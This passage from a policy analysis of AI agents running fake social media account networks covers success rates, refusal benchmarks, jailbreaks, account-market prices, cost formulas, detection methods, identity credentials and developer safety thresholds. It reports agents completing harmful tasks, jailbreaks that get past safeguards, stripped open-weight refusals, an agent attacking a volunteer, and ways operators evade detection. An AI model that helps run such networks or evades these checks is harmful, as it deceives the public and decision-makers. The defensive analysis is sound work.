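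The calculation for 200 accounts assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. But a website can block a whole batch at once, for instance when it recognises that the attempts have a common source. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a site blocks everything the agent tries, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 30 percent, but the chance of at least one success in five tries falls from 83 percent to just under 50 percent, and more tries cannot raise it above 50 percent.

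A published success rate of 30 percent could come from either of these situations. Researchers usually restart a test environment for every attempt, so nothing the agent did in the last attempt can count against it in the next. Real websites keep records of earlier activity. In the cases from real platforms, accounts seem to succeed or fail in batches rather than independently. Nine in ten of the accounts that IntelEye bought did not work, and Reddit's filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment. The share of an operator's accounts that get through will probably be lower than the test score.

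### Keeping accounts and identities for a month

If a platform removes 5 percent of an operator's remaining accounts each day, an operator who starts with 200 has 43 left after 30 days. If it removes 1 percent a day, 148 are left. To keep 200 accounts, the consultant's agent would have to open ten new ones a day in the first case and two in the second. At a 30 percent success rate, that means about 33 attempts a day or about seven. This daily rate of loss matters as much to her as anything the web-task tests measure, but they don't measure it because they run for minutes or hours on copies of websites where nobody is looking for fake accounts.

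The agent must also keep the personas apart. Each of the consultant's accounts publishes three messages a day, or 90 a month. If one message in a hundred contained a slip, such as a persona naming a different street from the one it named last week, only 40 percent of the accounts would get through the month without one. At one slip in a thousand, 91 percent would. Retrying doesn't help, since a resident may already have read the mistake. Keeping accounts therefore requires a more reliable agent than opening them, because an agent can retry a failed sign-up.

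Some slips have little effect. Most readers would never notice that a stranger's account had named a different street than before, and the fox8 botnet posted hundreds of open refusals without immediately losing its accounts. A slip that connects two accounts is worse, because someone who finds it can look for the operator's other accounts.

Memory tests give a rough idea of how often an agent would confuse its personas. In one that OpenAI reports, a model has to find a particular passage among eight similar ones in a long text. GPT-6 Astra got 96.3 percent right on texts of about half a million to a million tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). A month of the consultant's messages, 18,000 at 50 tokens each, would come to 900,000 tokens, not counting replies. If the agent had to look up one fact per message and had the same 3.7 percent error rate, it would get about 22 wrong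 in a day of 600 messages.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the agent doesn't need to keep everything in one text. It can write notes for each persona and read only the ones it needs, as the agents in the exile network's shared workspaces did with their memory files. OpenAI has added a similar feature to its programming agent, so it can now keep notes and search its earlier work when a session grows too long. The agent in the romance-baiting study used similar summaries to keep its conversations going for a week, but it had only one main conversation with each participant, and no reader could compare one persona with another.

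Anthropic has a test that more closely resembles a whole operation. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a simulated social media platform on which a model has to plan and run a covert campaign with an ordinary user's tools. Unlike the academic simulations, this one includes moderators and people who push back. One of the two scenarios is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic runs the test on versions of its models with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

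Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers the model's safety tests, ranks Claude Mythos 5.1 first at this task, narrowly ahead of the version of Opus 5.5 with reduced training, and Claude Opus 5 last. The ranking shows that capability at this task differs between models and may have been rising along with general ability. It doesn't show how any of them would do on a real platform, where moderators change their methods and users may have seen the same trick before.

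In a direct test, researchers would put agents on a platform that had agreed to it, leave them alone for 30 days, and count the accounts still working at the end. They would also have to record how often a person stepped in and how many personas had contradicted themselves. No public test has done this. A platform could run it more safely than anyone else by hiding the accounts from ordinary users, but then the test couldn't show whether those users might notice that the accounts were fake.

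### Refusing harmful tasks

*SafeArena* (2025) tested agents on 250 harmful tasks across four types of website and five categories of harm. It paired each task with a harmless counterpart so that researchers could tell whether an agent was unwilling or unable to do the harmful one. A language model then sorted the agents' records into four levels: refusing at once, refusing after starting, trying and failing, and succeeding.

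In *SafeArena*, GPT-4o completed 22.8 percent of the harmful tasks (57) and 34.4 percent of the harmless ones (86). If the two sets were equally difficult, safety training prevented only about a third of the harmful tasks the agent was able to complete, and lack of ability prevented many more. *SafeArena* also found that agents often attempted harmful tasks instead of refusing them. AgentHarm, a 2024 test that uses simulated tools instead of websites, found that leading models complied with many malicious requests.

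An agent's failure at a harmful task is poor protection because the next model may succeed. If an agent completed 86 percent of harmless tasks, as Fable 5 does on OSWorld-Verified, and kept GPT-4o's ratio between harmful and harmless completion rates, it would complete 57 percent of harmful tasks. This shows that as a model's skills grow, its refusals have to improve just to keep the amount of harm constant. The 57 percent figure is not a prediction for any current model, since developers have changed their safety training several times since GPT-4o.

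Newer models don't always get better at refusing harmful tasks. Anthropic reports that, of the models it compared in agent settings, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped with legitimate and ambiguous security work most often. In long conversations, it also did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations and surveillance. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the products might refuse more often than the scores suggest. But the result is hard to dismiss as a flaw in an outside test, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and had good reason to want a better result.

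OpenAI reports a large improvement on its own test of safety in computer use, where a lower score is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 percent, compared with 22.0 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.5 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. The test checks for damage that the user did not want, so it is relevant to an incident like the attack on the matplotlib volunteer, if the owner's account is true. It has little relevance to operators who want the damage, and an agent that follows its user's intentions more faithfully is, if anything, more useful to someone running fake accounts.

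Refusal is also harder to test for this subject than for most others. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful in itself, but a request to fill in a sign-up form or write a friendly comment about a tram isn't. The harm comes from doing these things 200 times under 200 names. An operator can also divide the work so that no single session reveals the whole plan, and single exchanges on the dating apps revealed very little. A model could score very well at refusing openly harmful tasks and still do most of the consultant's work.

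Operators can also reword a refused request and try again, as the makers of the Malaysian election platform did when they negotiated milder wording. If a model refused a request 90 percent of the time and each rewording were an independent try, an operator who tried five versions would have a 41 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Rewordings are not really independent, since a model that objects to the aim may refuse every version. The developer may also notice repeated refusals. Even so, a model that refuses most single requests can still end up helping an operator who keeps trying.

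Skilled attackers have more effective methods than rewording a request. In every system it tested, AISI found a jailbreak (a technique for overriding a model's safeguards) that worked across many kinds of harmful request. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so there is little reason to expect better models to be safer without further work.

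### Refusals in open-weight models

AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and that an operator can switch off any separate monitoring software. The operator therefore doesn't need a jailbreak. The developer can't fix a weakness after release, because the copy is on someone else's computer. A refusal score for an open-weight model therefore describes only the version that the developer released, not a copy that an operator has modified.

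Such an operator is limited by what its agents can do. In HLL, the Chinese developers' models (MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5V and Qwen-Max) solved only 9 to 20 percent of puzzles on clean pages, and almost none when the process also counted toward the score. Song and colleagues did not test DeepSeek, the model that IntelEye used, but similar scores would explain why a company might buy accounts and leave only the commenting to its agents.

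That limit may not last long. In late 2025 AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month estimate comes from a general index of model performance. The eight-month estimate, which AISI treats as an upper bound, comes from tests of how long a task a model can complete. Running accounts for weeks is closer to what those tests measure, so eight months is the better guess. If the gap still holds, by about May 2027 an operator could run an open model with the abilities of the September 2026 models, without refusals and without a developer reading the prompts.

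## What fake accounts cost and how platforms find them

An operator whose agents can't get past a sign-up form can buy accounts instead, as IntelEye did. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, describes a thriving market of sellers who receive those codes for other people. The sellers keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and charge a fee per code. The researchers built an index of these fees for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* summarises the index's data for the year to July 2025.

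One verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices also varied by platform, with global averages of $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The averages weight each seller's listed price by the number of verifications on sale, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, so they don't measure what buyers pay. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since many platforms now block virtual ones. If the first seller charged for failed attempts, each successful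 verification would cost almost five times the listed price.

In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations drove up demand on the messaging apps, because users there can see each other's phone numbers and the operations therefore need local ones. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without anyone noticing. This explanation is plausible, but the prices don't show who the buyers were. A 12 percent rise on 89 cents is also only about 11 cents, which is too little to deter buyers.

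### Buying fake engagement to see what platforms remove

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, buys fake engagement almost every year and tracks what happens to it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the autumn 2025 round. The researchers published 126 non-political posts from their own fake accounts and spent €252 on likes, comments, views, shares and followers. The engagement came from 30,011 accounts, and five weeks later the researchers checked how many still existed.

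| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Accounts gone after five weeks | Bought engagement left after four weeks | Implied mean life of an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% | 11 days |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% | 20 days |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% | 44 days |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% | 44 days |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% | 71 days |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% | 141 days |
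| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% | 857 days |

TikTok's engagement has two figures because the publication's text and table disagree. The last column is calculated by assuming that every account has the same chance of removal each day. The share left after 35 days is then e^(−35/L), where L is the mean life in days. On X, 18 percent were left, so L is 35/1.71, or about 20 days. TikTok's mean life of more than two years is extrapolated from five weeks of data, so it shows only that removal was rare.

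On average, the platforms removed 50.4 percent of the accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024. But a post can still look popular after the fake accounts that boosted it are removed. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all of the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, and on Bluesky all of the bought engagement remained.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that high account prices partly reflect a platform's efforts to block new accounts. This fits VKontakte but not X, which removed 82 percent of the accounts and still had some of the cheapest. Instagram's price is also odd, since a finished account cost less than a tenth of the average fee for verifying one. Sellers may have been clearing old stock or registering accounts by cheaper methods than those the index tracks. Either way, a buyer who needs accounts that last should expect to pay more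 than 0.8 cents.

### The daily cost of a network

The cost of running a network depends on how many accounts it has, how quickly platforms remove them, and how much of the work people do:

daily cost = N × (a/L + i) + H × w

N is the number of accounts, a is the price of one account, L is the mean life of an account in days, and i is the daily cost of AI per account. H is the total number of hours people work each day, and w is their hourly wage. The term a/L is the price of an account per day of its life, so an account that costs 20 cents and lasts 20 days costs one cent a day.

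Suppose an operator buys 1,000 accounts on X at 1.3 cents each, and they last 20 days on average. Each account posts three messages a day, as in the tram example. People who need two minutes per message would spend a total of 100 hours a day writing, which would cost €1,000 at an assumed wage of €10 an hour. The AI cost is also partly assumed. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that €10 buys thousands of AI-generated images. At 2,000 images for €10, one image a day costs half a cent per account. If the model also processes 15,000 tokens a day for each account, mostly to reread its notes and earlier conversation, at €3 per million tokens, the total is 5 cents per account per day.

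| Who does the work | Accounts | AI | People | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People type every message | €0.64 | €0 | €1,000 | €1,001 |
| Agents write, and a person spends ten seconds approving each message | €0.64 | €50 | €83 | €134 |
| Agents run the accounts, with one hour of supervision | €0.64 | €50 | €10 | €61 |

Wages make up nearly all the cost of the human-run network. In the last row, AI is the largest expense, at about 82 percent, and accounts make up 1 percent. If the AI cost only a cent per account, it would equal the wage for an hour's supervision, so the price of tokens determines which of the two is larger. Accounts are a small expense in both cases. Even if nine in ten purchased accounts failed, as IntelEye's did, they would cost about €6.40 a day.

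Faster removal would therefore do little to deter fake accounts on X through cost alone. The accounts would cost as much as the AI that runs them only if X removed each one after about six hours, or if each cost about €1, roughly the price of a WhatsApp verification. At €4 each, close to the Japanese average for one verification, the 1,000 accounts would cost €196 a day, more than three times all the other costs in the last row combined. At VKontakte's prices and removal rate, the accounts would already cost €66 a day, more than the AI.

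Some operators still have reason to employ people. Typing three messages a day takes a person six minutes, so an agent that costs 5 cents a day is cheaper only where labour costs more than about 50 cents an hour. Insiders in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than the models, which is consistent with this estimate. Scam conversations run longer than three messages a day, but longer conversations raise the cost of both agents and workers.

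The supervision figure is the least certain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues set up a program in which GPT-4o wrote posts, an image generator illustrated them and other software published them on every platform in the test. Nobody had to intervene after the setup. But that program worked through a list of prompts and didn't argue with anyone. An operator has more to check when the personas reply to strangers.

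The formula also treats every account as replaceable. That is true of bots that sell likes, which the Centre measured, but when a platform deletes a persona with six months of friendly conversation behind it, the operator also loses the relationships it had built. That loss would matter far more than the 1.3 cents to an operator like the tram consultant, who wants residents to trust her personas. Quiet personas may also last longer than accounts that like 50 unrelated posts in an afternoon.

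### Detection by content

Platforms can look for fake accounts by examining posts, but human readers are little help. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) puts people's accuracy at spotting AI text at 50 to 52 percent, about the same as guessing. It also describes automated detectors as unreliable on short texts, and most social media posts are short.

Comparing the posts of many accounts works better. *TeleTwin* tested this by hiding invented campaigns among up to 195 real Telegram channels. Most campaigns had ten channels, which posted ordinary news alongside the campaign's message. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked well on campaigns that did what the detector looked for, and no better than chance on the others. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between Russian and English, found every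 campaign whose channels posted the message four times a day.

The detector did much worse with quiet campaigns. When each channel posted one vague campaign message a day, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Catching eight of the ten channels in one quiet campaign meant also flagging 16.6 percent of the real channels, or about 32 if all 195 were active. The errors were also uneven. The detector flagged 27 percent of the channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones, probably because some communities relay the same sources more than others.

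The detector failed completely when the researchers replaced the real channels with simulated ones, whose posts were about 40 times more alike by its measure. The researchers warn that posts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with AI. The invented campaigns' channels were only two weeks old, which would have made them easier to catch, but none of the detectors used channel age.

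### Detection by behaviour

An operator can use a model to rewrite a post in seconds but can't change the date an account opened. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared text and account history as evidence on 2,432 old Twitter accounts. Given one bot and one human at random, a classifier that used only account history, such as age, followers and posting rate, rated the bot as more suspicious 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent for a classifier that used only text. Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to contain as many links, hashtags and mentions as human tweets do. The text classifier's score on that test fell from 84.2 to 78.5 percent, while the history classifier's score barely changed.

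The result probably overstates how well the classifier works. People labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles, so the classifier may have learned the clues those people used. Nearly half of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1 percent of the bots, which suggests that many of the human accounts belonged to well-known people and were easy to tell from bots. Account age was one of the best clues, with bot accounts about 2.7 years newer on average. But an operator can get around this by acquiring old accounts, as fox8's operator evidently did.

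Websites can also watch how a visitor uses the page. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had people and seven AI browsing agents book flights, shop and use a forum on a site built to record them. The agents' browsers often looked alike, but their typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them from people and from one another. The researchers' method detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, caught one. This suggests that agents can be recognised more reliably than current commercial systems manage. But the study covered agents doing ordinary errands, and an operator who modifies an agent to look human would be harder to catch. Recognising an agent also doesn't reveal whether it is booking a holiday for its owner or posing as a local resident to argue against trams.

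Meta has the most experience of finding fake accounts at scale. In August 2026, it judged that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations", because these and related methods had led it to every covert network in its report. This is good evidence that the methods find some networks that use AI, but the report could not include any networks they missed. Meta also expected the defenders' advantage to be temporary.

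Classifiers that rely on behaviour can't identify fake accounts that post nothing and add no friends. Meta removed about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had been almost inactive. Meta thinks someone was storing them so that they would look old when a scammer needed them. It found them partly through signals at registration and through their Hindi names, which a program had assembled so badly that some were unpronounceable, a mistake a language model could easily avoid.

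The changes on X are harder to reconcile with Meta's confidence. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, which found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, also reports that they now post at a slower pace. More of the pro-Russian accounts go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. They also use a median of six languages, up from two. The operators appear to be adapting to the signals that behavioural detectors rely on.

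This doesn't show that detection has failed. The accounts are on X, where Meta's systems don't operate, and Two Six Technologies did find them. Its models' precision averaged 86 percent, so about one in seven flagged accounts was a mistake. If fear of detection made operators post half as often, the detectors have already reduced each account's value. Operators could cheaply compensate by buying twice as many accounts, but the company saw no such increase. Its method also leaves out accounts that discuss only another country's politics and never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. Operators would most want to hide those accounts, so the full population may look even more human.

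### Detection by shared infrastructure

Accounts that look unrelated may still share a phone, an internet address, a payment card or a supplier. Meta found a gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages partly because a small number of devices connected to a huge number of them. Their claimed locations spanned many countries, but the core of the network led to people in Nigeria. The devices were better evidence than user complaints, because users seldom report accounts whose posts look like ordinary junk.

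This is the most expensive trace for an operator to remove. A model can write in 1,000 voices at little extra cost, but giving each account its own phone would take 1,000 phones. At €100 each, with a two-year lifespan, they would cost €137 a day, more than twice the total for the agent-run network. Few operators would buy that many. They can instead share devices among small groups of accounts or disguise their connections, as some of the Iranian networks that Meta removed in 2026 had done. Meta still found those networks, but nobody can count the ones it missed.

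Agents may also leave traces that identify them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines the timing of network traffic with browser behaviour to identify which agent is visiting a site. It would be suspicious if 200 supposed neighbours all used the same unusual agent, but it would mean little if they all used the most popular one, because thousands of innocent people would be using it too.

Sellers of fake engagement also share payment services. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten of the Centre's cryptocurrency payments and traced four to the seller. One address, belonging to a seller probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 26 months. A seller like that supplies many operators, so shutting it down would affect more accounts than removing one network, until its customers found another seller.

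### Platforms count what they catch

Meta (2026) told the UK Parliament that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9 percent of them before any user reported them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this rate as a share of the accounts that Meta acted against, so it does not account for the fake accounts that Meta missed. A platform that found 999 fake accounts by itself, removed one after a complaint and missed 10,000 would still have a rate of 99.9 percent.

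The rate also rises when a platform ignores complaints, because an account that users report but the platform leaves alone isn't counted. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts they had found to the platforms, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook removed the largest share, and X removed 2.5 percent.

The number of removals is just as hard to interpret. Meta's quarterly removals fell from 1.4 billion in late 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. That could mean there were fewer fake accounts, Meta got better at blocking them at sign-up, or it got worse at detecting them afterwards, since the count excludes blocked sign-ups. Meta also publishes an estimate of how common fake accounts are, which is closer to what outsiders want to know, but they have to trust Meta's method.

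Some removals are mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91 percent on Facebook for the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. The figure covers all kinds of violation, and Meta doesn't give one for fake accounts alone. At that error rate, 1.1 billion removals would include about 99 million mistakes, and even a much lower one would affect many real people.

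The Centre's purchases are a better test because the researchers knew which accounts were fake before any platform acted. Outsiders used to have another check, because platforms often gave researchers the data on networks they had removed. DiResta recalls this in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, and says the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Meta still publishes technical indicators for the networks it removes. But when the Centre asked platforms about its results, only TikTok replied. It then removed the fake activity from just the posts the researchers had shown it.

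### Phone and identity checks

Since detection misses an unknown number of accounts, platforms could make each account harder to get. Stricter phone checks seem to do this, because in the Cambridge price data a verification costs almost 50 times as much in Japan as in Britain. But an operator can buy a British verification unless the platform requires a local number. Labels that show an account's country, which X introduced in late 2025, would make a foreign number more conspicuous, though many sellers offer ways around the labels.

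Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers. Sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025 after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, but they kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge index could show whether British prices rise as a result.

Requiring a phone number puts users' privacy at risk. People keep the same number for years, so a company or a thief with two databases can match the same person in both. In countries that require ID to buy a SIM card, the number can also be traced to a name. The risk is greatest for people who have good reason to write anonymously, such as the Iranians whom the exile network profiled by city and arrest history. A full identity check exposes them even more directly and shuts out people who have no documents. The owner of a legitimate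 agent can lend it a phone number, but the agent's account then looks to the platform like another human account.

Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, in force since December 2025, requires platforms to check users' ages rather than their identities. Meta told the UK Parliament that there are serious questions about whether the ban works and that app stores should do the checking, which would also move the burden to other companies. An age check wouldn't stop an adult from running 200 accounts, because the same face or document could pass the check for each one. To prevent that, the platform would have to keep a record of who had already passed, and that record is what makes the check a threat to privacy.

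### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is meant to avoid that trade-off. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, who proposed the term in 2024, describe it as a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without the holder's name. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one. When the holder joins a website, their phone proves mathematically that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that site and different on every other site. The site could refuse a second sign-up because it would produce the same code, but two sites could not compare codes to track a person.

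The tram consultant would then need 200 people instead of 200 phone numbers. She could still pay residents to lend her their credentials. At an invented price of €5 a month each, renting 1,000 credentials would add €167 a day to the cost of a network. A site could also refuse the code of anyone whose account it had removed. Losing an account would then be a much bigger setback than it is when a replacement costs 1.3 cents. A credential proves that a person obtained it, but an agent can still operate the account. These measures would not have prevented the attack on the matplotlib volunteer, which took one agent and one account.

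Privacy depends largely on the issuer, because it has to know enough about everyone to recognise a second application. World, an identity project that launched publicly in 2023, does this by scanning people's irises, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data. Credentials would protect anonymous speech better than identity checks, because the site never learns a name. But a government issuer could refuse a credential to a dissident, and a strict limit of one account per person would stop people from keeping separate accounts for, say, work and a support group. A company's AI customer-service agent would have no credential of its own, so sites would need another way to admit it.

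The closest thing to a public rollout of personhood credentials is the European digital identity wallet, which EU law requires every member state to offer its residents by the end of 2026. A wallet can confirm a single fact, such as that its holder is over 18, but that doesn't limit anyone to one account. To serve as a personhood credential, it would also need the site-specific code.

### Declared identifiers for agents

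Platforms could also ask agents to identify themselves. In the simplest version, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website, and the site checks the signature against a public list to see which company's agent sent it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. A fuller version would also make the agent traceable to its owner, as Shambaugh wanted after the matplotlib attack.

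Moltbook's check on owners in 2026 was a weak form of this, since it led only to an X account, which could be anonymous. An identifier that leads to a person requires checking who that person is, which brings back part of the privacy problem. As a compromise, a registrar could hold the owner's name and release it only under a court order. Owners would also need a different identifier for each site, or anyone who compared sites' records could reconstruct all the tasks they had given an agent. A writer who publishes through an agent would still have to trust the registrar, which would be unwise under some governments.

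Legitimate agents have the most to gain from an identifier. A site that can't tell a shopping agent from a spammer's may block both, which hurts people who use agents because a disability makes web forms difficult. But covert operators don't have to sign anything, and an open-weight model on private hardware has no company to sign for it. The identifier helps against these operators only if a site can also recognise undeclared agents. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible for today's browsing agents. A site could then admit declared agents, ask undeclared ones for an identifier, and treat only those that claim to be people as suspicious.

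## Capability thresholds and the controls they would trigger

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then put work on Astra under its strictest security rules, paused many training and evaluation jobs until engineers had moved them to better-isolated machines, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

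A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. OpenAI had begun some of its changes after a security incident in July, but it made them stricter for Astra because of the threshold, before any customer had used the model. This took considerable time and money. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft have no threshold for the ability to run many accounts. Their closest rules cover persuasion or autonomy in general.

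### OpenAI's framework without persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion and graded it from low to critical, as it did hacking, weapons and model autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, so a high grade for persuasion could have stopped a release.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. It now addresses it through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI also made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication "research categories", for which it develops tests but has no thresholds yet. Fortune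 reported that some safety experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, which plainly covers fake accounts. But it sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation, so there is no manipulation threshold for a model to cross. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing before release.

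The document also covers severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The dating-app network that Anthropic found would have reached $1 billion only if its 25,000 users had lost an average of $40,000 each. An influence operation may never cause a measurable loss.

OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control comes closer to covering agents that run many accounts. One of its examples is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which would describe an agent that replaces accounts as fast as a platform removes them. But a model at that tier also outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. Long before it reached that level, an agent could run 200 accounts that pose as local residents in an argument about a tram line.

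### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Of the four companies' frameworks, only Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a written threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" when people interact with it, in a way that could reasonably add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

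DeepMind tests models early enough to get a warning before they reach a threshold. To test for manipulation, it has run experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such explicit instructions (Google DeepMind, 2026). They measured participants' attitudes before and after, as well as what participants then did. The researchers recorded both how well the manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. For covert accounts, how well it works matters more, because an operator would give explicit instructions.

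If a model crosses the threshold, DeepMind has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to approve the safety case before the model's external release. Possible safeguards include user verification, account moderation and monitoring. DeepMind also recommends protecting the model's parameters from theft by well-resourced criminal groups and insiders. It decided against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself in other ways.

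*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism is fair for this threshold, which gives no number for either "substantially" or "high stakes".

The larger problem for a multi-account operation is that DeepMind's threshold concerns persuasion through interaction with the model. None of the tram consultant's personas has to change anyone's mind by much if the council is impressed by how many there are. A model with ordinary persuasive ability and an excellent memory could run her whole campaign without coming near the threshold.

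### Anthropic's test without a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic leaves other harms mainly to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers. In December 2025, Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with a California law. The launch announcement did not mention manipulation, but Anthropic now lists it among the risks the framework assesses.

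Yet Anthropic also has the test closest to this subject, which checks whether its models can plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had run this check for the first time. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* defines the score as the average share of 70 success criteria that a model meets in each scenario. Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. In July, Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Opus 5 without refusal training "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation".

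That wording implies Anthropic has some level in mind, but the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no requirements for a model that reaches it. Opus 5 also ranked last among the models Anthropic compared in September, so its result is little reassurance about newer models.

Mythos Preview with its normal training completed almost none of the test because it refused from the start. Anthropic's conversational tests, which imitate an operator working step by step, gave slightly worse results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. These figures are more relevant because real operators are more likely to work step by step than to ask for an entire covert campaign at once.

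Even a new threshold in Anthropic's policy would commit the company to less than it once would have. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

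### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models one way to comply with their duties under the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Two hundred fake residents lobbying a council over a tram line could count as deception of decision-makers, though the code is meant for manipulation on a larger scale.

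The Code leaves developers to set the thresholds. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, using evidence such as model evaluations and monitoring after release. They must base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). They must also apply safeguards throughout a model's life and protect it against theft or unauthorised release (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025).

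OpenAI's May 2026 public summary for the Code has no measurable threshold for manipulation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added harmful manipulation to its list in February, after the EU had finalised the Code, but Microsoft is still researching how to test for it and what level of risk to accept. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the requirement as the institute summarises it. Any number the companies chose now might be arbitrary, but even a provisional one would let outsiders see when a model had passed it.

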